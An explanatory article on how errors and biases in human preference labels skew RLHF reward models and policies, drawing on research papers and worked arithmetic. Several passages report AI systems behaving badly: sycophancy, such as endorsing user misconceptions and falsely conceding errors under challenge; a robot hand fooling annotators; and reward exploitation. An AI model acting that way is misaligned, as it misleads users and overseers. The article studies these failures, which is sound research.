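# How small errors in human feedback skew RLHF, and how much human judgement to keep in training

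## How do human judgements become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. It is best known for its use in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that an observer can learn what people want from what they choose. A 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the current form of the method.

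Developers use RLHF because the qualities they want in an answer are hard to write down as a formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as a method that emerged for such problems. The model learns from human judgements, including their faults. If the people judging consistently favour long or flattering answers, for example, the trained model can acquire the same bias. A skew is a consistent departure from the judgements that developers meant to capture, whether in the labels, the scores or the finished model.

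### Collecting labels

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers trained models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. In one post, a woman planning her wedding dreads shopping for a dress. Her mother left when she was fourteen, she fears breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law, and she is having trouble with her bridal party. In summary A, she has doubts about trying on dresses and about whether her bridal party can get things done. In summary B, she expects to turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. Summary A covers more of the post but wrongly includes doubts about trying on dresses, which the woman never mentions. Summary B is accurate but misses most of the story. Four annotators (people who compare or rate answers for pay) chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this pair by hand from ten that had divided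 their annotators, so it is harder than most.

Each of those seven choices is a preference label, a record of which of two answers to the same prompt someone preferred. The project normally collected one label per pair to get through more pairs, so the training data would typically contain only an "A" or a "B" for a case like this.

Other projects collected labels differently. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the annotators had to guess what a stranger had wanted. At Anthropic, annotators held open-ended conversations with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement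 Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, however strong they were.

A preference label records only that one answer was better than the other. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, both answers can be wrong, and a model can still learn from the label.

### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number instead of text. Given a prompt x and an answer y, it produces a reward r(x, y). To connect rewards with choices, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how likely people are to prefer one answer to another:

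P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. In symbols, it minimises the loss

L(r) = −E log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

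where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and E is the average over all labels. For the wedding post, taken alone with its seven labels, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing A equals 4/7. That corresponds to a reward difference of ln(4/3), or about 0.29. With only one label on the pair, the reward model would have to pick up how contested it is from similar pairs elsewhere in the data.

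Only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt carry information, so a reward of 3 means nothing until one knows what the other answers receive. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. The zero point is therefore a convention, and InstructGPT's developers set it at the average reward of answers their annotators had written.

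Anthropic's researchers tested whether the scores behave like probabilities by comparing predicted choices with actual ones. The two matched closely for reward models trained only on helpfulness labels, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels were slightly under-confident. The match holds for answers like those in the training data, but the researchers found significant failures once training pushed towards much higher scores.

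### Optimising the policy

The policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers to a prompt. It starts out as the base policy π₀, typically a model that has already learned from example answers. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's answers. The KL coefficient τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Developers include this penalty because the reward model was trained on only a narrow range of answers and its scores become unreliable outside that range. The penalty also discourages the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

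The problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

So the best policy is proportional to the base policy times exp(reward/τ), and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the two wedding summaries Z(x) cancels, and the odds of producing A rather than B are multiplied by exp(0.29/τ). This factor is 4/3 when τ = 1 and about 18 when τ = 0.1, which shows in simple form how optimisation can enlarge a slight tilt. Rafailov and colleagues write β for τ, but Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write β for 1/τ, so a large β means weak optimisation in Rafailov's notation and strong optimisation in Shapira's.

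Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. Developers instead approximate the solution with reinforcement learning, traditionally using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, the trainer subtracts the KL penalty, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher net scores. How far the policy moves from its starting point depends heavily on τ. In the Reddit project, three runs with the same starting point and reward model ended at divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 when τ was 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 respectively.

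Best-of-N selection uses the reward model without further training. It samples N answers from the base policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Increasing N strengthens the optimisation, but the effect grows slowly. The divergence from the base policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.2 for 64 samples and only 5.2 for 512.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the exact solution to express the reward as τ · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) plus a term that cancels between two answers to the same prompt. DPO can then train the policy directly on the preference labels, with the same logistic loss and no separate reward model.

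Developers often repeat this loop several times. A new policy produces different answers from the old one, and Lambert notes that labels work best on answers from the current family of models. Each round can also introduce new labelling errors.

### Random error, systematic error and uneven data

A random error is a labelling mistake unrelated to any feature of the answers, such as when an annotator misreads a line or hits the wrong button. These mistakes favour one kind of answer as often as another, so they average out over many labels.

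Systematic error favours answers with a particular feature. Anthropic's annotators often preferred replies that contained web links, even when the links did not work. The researchers had not expected the annotators to do much fact-checking. More labels from the same people, working in the same way, would contain the same preference and only reinforce it in the reward model.

Feedback data can be uneven even when every label accurately records what somebody preferred, because the dataset may contain far more labels from some groups, or on some subjects, than others. Casper and colleagues report that roughly half of InstructGPT's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. They add that OpenAI selected annotators partly for agreement with its own researchers, which narrows the range of judgements further.

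The standard mathematical model includes only one of these faults, random noise. Casper and colleagues describe it as a single human with a single reward function, whose feedback depends on that person, the example and the noise. They also list ways in which practice departs from this model. Mistakes can be correlated across annotators. For example, people asked to pick text that satisfies certain constraints may all come to favour evasive answers. Annotators may also lack information. In one experiment, a robotic hand learned to move between the viewer and an object instead of towards the object, because annotators watching on a flat screen could not tell the difference.

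Casper and colleagues call a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could address it, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method other than RLHF. They count careless mistakes and unrepresentative annotators as tractable. The fundamental problems include people's inability to judge difficult work well and models' ability to mislead them. Systematic error therefore falls into both categories, though they describe the distinction as soft. For example, developers can tell annotators to click links they would otherwise skip, and pay them for the time, but can't instruct them to spot flaws beyond their expertise.

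### How often annotators agree

Two people choosing at random would agree on half of all pairs. Agreement in the best-known projects was higher, but not by much. The historical figures below include *Safe RLHF* (2023), which asked about helpfulness and safety separately and compared the answers with those to a single overall question.

| Source | Year | Who agreed with whom | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
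| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Annotators with each other | 72% |
| | | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 2022 | Annotators who supplied training data | 72.6% |
| | | Annotators who supplied none | 77.3% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 2022 | Annotators with researchers | about 63% |
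| *Safe RLHF* | 2023 | Annotators, on helpfulness | 69.0% |
| | | Annotators, on safety | 66.5% |
| | | Annotators, on one overall preference | 61.7% |

Mistakes and differences in taste can produce the same agreement rate, so the roughly 30% disagreement can't be read as an error rate. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each annotator independently misses it 16% of the time. Two annotators then agree on about 73% of pairs, close to the InstructGPT figure. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but tastes are evenly split on 55% of pairs and everyone agrees on the rest. Agreement is again about 73%. More careful labelling would help only in the first case.

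High agreement is no more reliable a guide. If every annotator always chose the longer answer, they would agree perfectly and be wrong wherever the shorter one was better. Annotators from a single background might also agree readily, and their agreement rate would not show whose views were missing.

Telling these faults apart takes a different kind of evidence, and some of these projects provide a little. The researchers on the Reddit project agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, and about 95% when they had discussed the pairs first. Much of their disagreement therefore probably came from one person overlooking something another could point out, although discussion can also lead people to agree on a view that is no more correct. The *Safe RLHF* figures suggest that the question itself is a source of disagreement, because people who weigh helpfulness against safety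 differently will disagree on an overall preference even when they judge each quality the same way.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks most closely at why annotators disagree, using two datasets with several annotators per pair of answers. Agreement was low, with Cohen's kappa at 0.27 and 0.39 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and annotators' preferences diverged on 39% and 24% of pairs. The researchers sorted samples of the divergent pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Differences over how much detail an answer should give contributed to 38% of cases in one dataset and 44% in the other. Vague prompts contributed to about a fifth of cases in both. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or judged less serious, were a factor in 14% and 24%. The samples were small and the sorters agreed only moderately, so the exact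 percentages deserve little weight, but the sorting would have to be badly wrong for carelessness to be the main cause.

Even this does not settle which fault a given dataset has. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals differ over length, but they also cite earlier work in which annotators as a group leaned towards longer answers. The same disagreements can therefore reflect both each person's honest taste and a skew in the combined judgements. The reward model cannot be relied on to preserve these disagreements either. Standard reward models trained by Zhang and colleagues gave similar reward differences to pairs on which people disagreed and pairs on which they agreed, even when the training data included every individual label.

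### Human labels beside AI feedback and automatic checks

Human comparisons now supply only part of the training signal. Lambert divides the training that follows a model's initial stage into learning from example answers, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable results. For mathematics and code, a program that checks the solution can replace the reward model. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained it partly this way. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a version trained on rule-based rewards alone tended to mix languages in its answers. The developers used example answers and preference training in the final stages to fix its prose.

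*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe that follows a similar order. Stages with rewards that are hard to game mostly come early. RLHF comes last, to improve open-ended answers that no program can check, and the researchers consider it the stage where the model is most likely to exploit its reward. They commissioned no new human annotation for any stage. The RLHF stage relies on a judge model, so any human judgement in it is indirect. Using labels or scores from a language model in place of a person's is called AI feedback.

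*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further in merging the two roles. It describes dropping the conventional reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy itself grades answers using rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, and the paper reports that a minimal set of varied human annotations is enough. Rubrics and preferences are now the two main forms of supervision where automatic checks are unavailable, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), but researchers have rarely been able to compare them directly in expert fields because they lacked data in which the same experts supplied both.

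Cost explains much of the shift away from human preference data. Lambert estimates that a small contract for this data costs about $500,000 over six weeks, and many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. He says the exact balance of human and AI feedback in the largest developers' latest models is not publicly known.

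## Which labelling errors cancel out, and which survive?

Random errors do not disappear from a dataset. They pull every preference rate towards 50%, but they leave the better answer ahead. Suppose careful annotators would choose answer A over answer B a share p of the time, and random mistakes then flip a share e of the labels. The share of labels favouring A becomes

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

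Suppose mistakes flip each label with probability e. The recorded share of votes for A is then the votes for A that aren't flipped plus the votes for B that are. At e = 0.1, a true share of 0.73 falls to 0.684, and the reward difference under the Bradley-Terry model falls from about 1 to 0.77. A's lead over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so A keeps its majority as long as mistakes flip fewer than half the labels.

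Random errors shrink strong preferences more than weak ones. When mistakes flip 10% of labels, no answer can win more than 90% of its comparisons, so even a unanimous preference looks like a reward difference of only 2.2. Halving every reward has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the KL coefficient τ, so random error acts roughly like weaker optimisation.

Developers can compensate by collecting more labels. When two answers are closely matched, finding out which one people prefer takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, where e is the error rate. That is 1.6 times as many at e = 0.1, four times as many at 0.25 and 25 times as many at 0.4.

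### Errors that favour one kind of answer

Suppose that annotators judge 90% of pairs carefully and always pick the longer answer on the other 10%. A shorter answer that would get a share p of the labels under careful judgement now gets only 0.9p, so it wins a majority only if p exceeds 0.5/0.9, or about 55.6%. If its true support is between 50% and 55.6%, it loses to a longer answer that people like less.

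The tilt also distorts pairs whose order it doesn't reverse. If the better answer has 73% support, it gets 65.7% of the labels when it is the shorter one, for a reward difference of 0.65, and 75.7% when it is the longer one, for a difference of 1.14. The reward model learns different reward differences for the same quality gap, depending on which answer is longer.

Collecting more labels here only makes the wrong result more certain. Suppose a shorter answer has true support of 54%, which the tilt reduces to 48.6%. With 101 labels on the pair, the sampling error is about five percentage points, and the shorter answer still wins a majority by chance about 39% of the time. With 10,001 labels, the sampling error is half a percentage point, and the shorter answer wins about 0.3% of the time.

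Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a general formula for this. If a share f of labels comes from conditions that shift the preference rate by δ, the overall rate shifts by fδ, however many labels there are. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a rate of 0.50 becomes 0.53, which adds 0.12 to the reward difference. They hypothesise that stressful or distressing work shifts annotators' judgement, and their numbers are illustrations rather than measurements.

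In their model, a lean that annotators share survives averaging even if they work independently, while correlation between annotators slows the averaging of random error. If 1,000 people in teams of 200 each supply one label, and labels within a team have a correlation of 0.1, the labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators, so the true loss could be much smaller. Still, a large number of labels does not guarantee that the random errors have averaged out.

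### Noise tests on graded ratings

Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels support the arithmetic for random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinal feedback, in which annotators also record how strongly they prefer an answer. The scale has seven levels, from −3 to +3, where the sign shows which answer the annotator preferred and zero means the two are roughly equal. The reward model learns thresholds that divide reward differences into seven bands, one for each level.

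The researchers corrupted a growing share of the training labels in two ways. In one test they replaced each affected label with a level drawn at random, and in the other they moved it one level up or down. They then measured how often the reward model picked the better answer on RewardBench, a benchmark with clean labels.

| Share of labels corrupted | Accuracy, labels replaced at random | Accuracy, labels moved one level |
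|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.828 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.829 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.846 |

Accuracy falls gradually under random replacement, as the flip formula predicts, because replacing a share of labels with coin tosses has the same effect as flipping half that share. Even at 75% replacement, the better answer keeps a small lead, though this is hard to detect in a training set of fewer than 9,000 examples. The signal vanishes only at 100%, where accuracy drops close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

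Moving labels by one level did almost no harm, even when it affected every label. Afsharrad and colleagues call this "systematic shift noise" and say it models annotators who misjudge the strength of their preferences. But each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the errors favoured neither answer and were unrelated to any feature, which makes them random errors in the sense used here. They were also too small to turn the losing answer into the winner, because a move of one level can turn +1 into 0 or +2 but not into −1. Accuracy was higher at 100% corruption than at 75%, so differences of a few points in this column are probably due to chance.

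The result therefore doesn't rule out serious harm from errors tied to a feature of the answers, such as length. If every label moved one level towards the longer answer, the label for two equally good answers would always slightly favour the longer one. Adjusting the thresholds could not correct this, because the direction of the error depends on which answer is longer, not on how annotators use the scale. But the reward model could easily fit the error by giving longer answers higher scores.

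In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) proves a general version of this for ordinary pairwise labels. If annotators consistently favour some format, and this adds a fixed amount b to the appeal of each answer that has it, the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels perfectly with b included in the reward. A developer would not detect this bias by checking how well the reward model predicts new labels from the same people.

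Whether a uniform shift matters also depends on what the model has to predict. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, trained a small model to predict ratings from 0 to 10 given by language models playing different people. On clean data it explained about 58% of the variation in ratings. It still explained more than 50% when random noise of up to three points affected 30% of the raters. Consistent shifts of up to two points and a reluctance to use the ends of the scale did more damage, pushing the figure below 40% when half the raters were affected. Adding two points to every rating makes each one wrong but doesn't change their order, so this habit would do no harm in pairwise comparisons.

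### When some pairs are harder to judge than others

Annotators make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, though so far we have given every pair the same error rate. Earlier work on noise-resistant training mostly made the same assumption. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) keep the flip formula but let e vary from pair to pair. They expect higher rates for long answers, for text that is hard to follow and for answers of similar quality. If a pair's own rate exceeds one half, its order is reversed, even if the average rate across the dataset is low.

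Estimates of the average flip rate vary widely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran error-detection software on five public preference datasets. It flagged 1.44% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, which was labelled by both humans and AI, and 47.77% in SHP, which was labelled only by humans. These figures can't all be flip rates. If random mistakes had flipped 48% of labels, every answer's lead would have shrunk to less than 5% of its true size. The software probably also flags genuine differences in taste, so the figures are weak evidence of how often annotators make mistakes.

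The harm from mislabelling a difficult pair depends on why the pair is difficult. Mistakes between two nearly equal answers do little harm, since neither choice is bad. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates related mistakes in labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. The simulated labels flip more often when the two preferences are close in strength, and the paper reports that its training method is robust to these flips. Xing is more concerned with pairs that are hard because the important difference is hidden. One answer might be fluent but subtly misleading, and a hurried annotator may judge it as good as a sound one. Labels split evenly in both cases, and a standard reward model gives the two answers similar rewards.

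In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

η + β(R_A − R_B)

R is the value an annotator would assign to an answer after full deliberation. The multiplier β is how much of the difference in R between two answers the annotator notices, and η is any default preference, such as for a familiar format. When η is zero, the number of labels needed to find the better answer is proportional to 1/β², so halving β quadruples it, and at β = 0 no number of labels is enough.

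Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most annotators are right about every pair. In one of Xing's examples, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and annotators find the difference between B and C easy to see but the other differences hard. With one choice of numbers, they prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. When all three pairs appear equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their total share of wins. B's total is 1.28 and A's is 1.20, so the reward model puts B first, and more labels of the same kind would not change that.

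Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. If a single score per model explained the votes, the log-odds of each model beating the next would sum to zero around any loop of three or more models. Among 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was inconsistent with a single score, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). This is evidence against a single score, but the inconsistency is small. Xing acknowledges that pooling different prompts and voters could also produce it, so the test does not show that limited attention was the cause.

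### How far can the reward go wrong?

All these examples involve a mismatch between how people behave and how the training method assumes they behave. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examine how much damage a small mismatch can do. They study demonstrations rather than comparisons. A person performs a task, and a learner looks for the reward that makes the person's actions most probable. This requires an assumption about how people act, usually that they choose better actions more often.

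Their first main theorem shows that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. It holds for any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any assumed model. However small a KL divergence we choose, there is a possible human who differs from the model by less than that in every situation and for every reward. Yet the squared error in the reward the learner infers for this human exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The theorem doesn't rely on unlucky data, because each recorded action is the one this human was most likely to take.

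The proof changes the human's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers are valuable when the reward parameter θ is near 1, and low numbers are valuable when it is near 0. The person behaves as the learner assumes, except that when θ is close to 0, they greatly overvalue numbers in a small interval around one point. The interval can be so narrow that their overall behaviour barely changes. If that point is 1 and the learner sees the person choose it, the learner infers that θ is near 1 when it is near 0.

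Nobody expects real people to have a quirk at exactly the points that end up in the dataset. The other main theorem rules out such cases with two assumptions. One is that a single reward best explains the data once the learner knows how the person really behaves. The other is strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of each action, plotted against the reward parameter, bends downwards everywhere by at least some constant c. Both the real and the assumed behaviour must satisfy it. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Under these assumptions

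E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E KL(h ‖ ĥ)

Here θ* is the true reward parameter, θ̂ is the inferred one, h is the person's real behaviour and ĥ is the assumed behaviour. The expectation on the left runs over possible datasets, and the one on the right over the situations the person encounters. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the expected squared error, so better models of human behaviour give a stronger guarantee. The guarantee weakens as c approaches zero, and log-concavity can fail even in simple tasks. For example, the researchers describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best choice for low and high values of θ, but not for those in between.

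Their experiments found the stable pattern rather than the catastrophic one. In three small grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, simulated players misjudged their thrusters or were still learning to play. The researchers also collected games from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the assumed behaviour moved closer to that of these players, the error in the inferred reward fell. In each experiment, however, the learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, while a reward model for language has to learn far more.

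These results apply to pairwise labels only by analogy. The length example fits the optimistic theorem well enough. For two equally good answers, the tilt moves the preference rate from 50% to 55%, a KL divergence of only 0.005, and the reward difference is off by 0.20. But the analogy weakens when preferences are lopsided. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-probability of a label, as a function of the reward difference, has curvature of magnitude p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one answer is preferred. This falls from 0.25 for an evenly split pair to 0.0001 when p is 0.9999, which is almost no curvature to support a bound.

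*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows the same weakness with pairwise labels. If people prefer A to C with probability 0.9999 and B to C with probability 0.98, the Bradley-Terry model implies that they prefer A to B 99.5% of the time. If the first probability falls by about two percentage points, to 0.9801, the implied preference for A over B drops to 50%.

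Random errors can cause such a change when they affect some comparisons more than others. If mistakes flip 3% of the labels comparing A with C and none of those comparing B with C, the implied preference for A over B falls to about 40%, and the ranking reverses. If they flip the same share on both pairs, A stays ahead. Direct comparisons of A and B would reveal the mistake, but a reward model has to score many answers that nobody has compared directly.

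Hong and colleagues also measure error in the reward rather than in the behaviour that results from optimising it, because some environments amplify small differences between the learned reward and the true one. A bound on reward error therefore does not bound how far a trained policy will drift.

### Mistaking what people had to choose from

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

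The researchers tested such mistakes with simulated people demonstrating routes through four grid worlds containing lava. For each kind of mistake, they measured regret, the true reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set of options rather than the right one. When the person's actual options and the robot's assumed set both included the best route, average regret stayed between −0.04 and 0.04. It rose to 0.228 when the person couldn't take the best route but the robot's set included everything the person could do. It reached 2.059 when the person couldn't take the best route and the robot's set also left out some of the person's options.

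The last case is so harmful because the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. In one example, a person who has only two routes, both bad, picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumes shorter routes with less lava were available, so it infers that the person wants a long walk through lava, the opposite of what they want.

Some mistakes do no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero when the person would make the same choice from either set and when each mismatch is as likely as the same mismatch with the two sets swapped. Each harmful mistake is then offset by an equally likely one that helps by the same amount.

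The averages need some caution because there were only 24 cases of each kind, the median regret was zero throughout, and a few extreme cases account for much of the 2.059. The researchers also drew the sets at random without holding the size of the mismatch constant, so the effect of its kind can't be separated from the effect of its size. A separate test shows that a small mistake can still cause substantial regret. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also allowed for one that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. That extra route led to a regret of 0.666.

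Pairwise comparison can have this problem too, even though the options are just the two answers on the screen. An annotator who skims a long answer and misses its best paragraph is in much the same position as the shopper. Reward-model training treats the label as a judgement of the whole answer, so it counts a strength the annotator never noticed as one they rejected.

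## What systematic errors do annotators make?

Annotators sometimes prefer answers that agree with the user or sound convincing even when those answers are wrong. They also seem to favour longer answers, though this is harder to establish because longer answers often contain more of what the reader needs. Other errors occur when annotators have no real opinion about the answers, react to the wording of a question, or misread.

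### Agreement, confidence and length

The classic evidence on agreement is now three years old. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful and empathetic they were and whether they matched the user's views. The researchers then used these comparisons to predict which reply the annotator had chosen:

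P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φᵢ is +1 if reply A is ahead on feature i, −1 if B is ahead and 0 if they tie. The weight αᵢ shows how much the feature counts when everything else is equal. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward that adds up the features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, almost as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (about 72%).

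Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which reply annotators preferred, though not always the strongest. Annotators also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about six percentage points, so between two otherwise equal replies, even the strongest feature turns a 50% chance into about 56%, a reward difference of 0.24.

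The ranking deserves some caution. The figure for agreement combines two features, agreement with views the user stated and with views the user implied, while each of the other figures covers one. Truthfulness was judged by GPT-4. If it misjudged a user's view that was correct, the regression would attribute the annotator's choice to agreement even if the annotator chose the response for its accuracy.

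Sharma and colleagues tested more directly how people judge convincing wrong answers, using 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they wrote a prompt in which a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. They paired an answer that corrected the user and explained why with one that endorsed the mistake. To make the endorsement persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd-workers then chose between the two answers, without internet access or fact-checking tools.

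The crowd-workers usually chose the correct answer, but less reliably on harder misconceptions, meaning those that the model Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. They were not the users in the prompts, so the wrong answers did not flatter them, although some may have shared the misconception. Evidently, a well-argued falsehood can persuade people who cannot check it.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 made a similar mistake more often, scoring the endorsement above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. Anthropic had trained the reward model on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored above the endorsement, but they still lost 45% of the time on the hardest group of misconceptions. Much of the 95% therefore probably reflects higher scores for detail and polish rather than for agreement.

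This is only indirect evidence about length, because a correction with reasons is more helpful than a bare one, and preferring more detail is often sensible. To show that annotators make a mistake about length, an experiment would have to add words without adding content and check whether people still chose the longer version. A preference for formatting is hard to call an error for the same reason, since headings and lists can make an answer easier to use. The dead web links that Anthropic's annotators liked are a clearer case of error, because they have no value to the reader.

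It is less certain how far these habits explain sycophancy in finished models. All five assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2023 were sycophantic. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer. But optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers made models less likely to repeat a user's mistake, while reinforcement learning made them more likely to. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began.

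Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families at successive stages of training in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every version with further training. That training includes learning from example answers as well as from preferences, so human labels are a plausible cause but not the only one. Research on sycophancy also relies heavily on researchers' own definitions. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five different ways of measuring sycophancy and noted that existing research does not check whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

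### Labels with no stable preference behind them

An annotator can also supply a label without having a preference. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is common in RLHF data, especially on questions of value. They draw on sixty years of survey research, beginning with a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. He found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers, which suggested they had no opinion to report.

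Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four kinds. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated AI answers. In each example, the same person rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once.

| Kind of response | What happened | Example, with ratings out of 100 | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator had no view but gave a rating anyway | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
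| Constructed preference | The annotator formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misread the answer or the task | A reply that only repeated the question: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The annotator had a real but unsettled view | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

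Each kind of response needs a different remedy. The researchers would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, redesign the question where people construct preferences on the spot, and fix the task or screen annotators where artifacts appear. Only genuine preferences justify methods that represent a range of views.

To tell them apart, the researchers propose four consistency tests. Annotators can rate the same item again later, rate a reworded version, see the two answers in the opposite order, or judge several items that involve the same value. A person with a settled view should respond similarly each time. These tests miss important differences in how annotators interpret words. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean supportive, both will look consistent. Finding such differences requires interviews or comparisons between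 groups.

PRISM compared 683 pairs of ratings that one person had given to nearly identical prompts, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. 136 pairs (20%) met that threshold. However, only 65 of the 136 involved the same answer, and people can reasonably give different scores to different answers. The convincing cases are the 44 in the table, which involved both the same answer and the same model and had an average gap of 35 points.

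The split between the four kinds is less reliable. The researchers classified each case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting or a thank-you, so they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. Because they examined only inconsistent ratings, the 44 cases do not show how common non-attitudes are.

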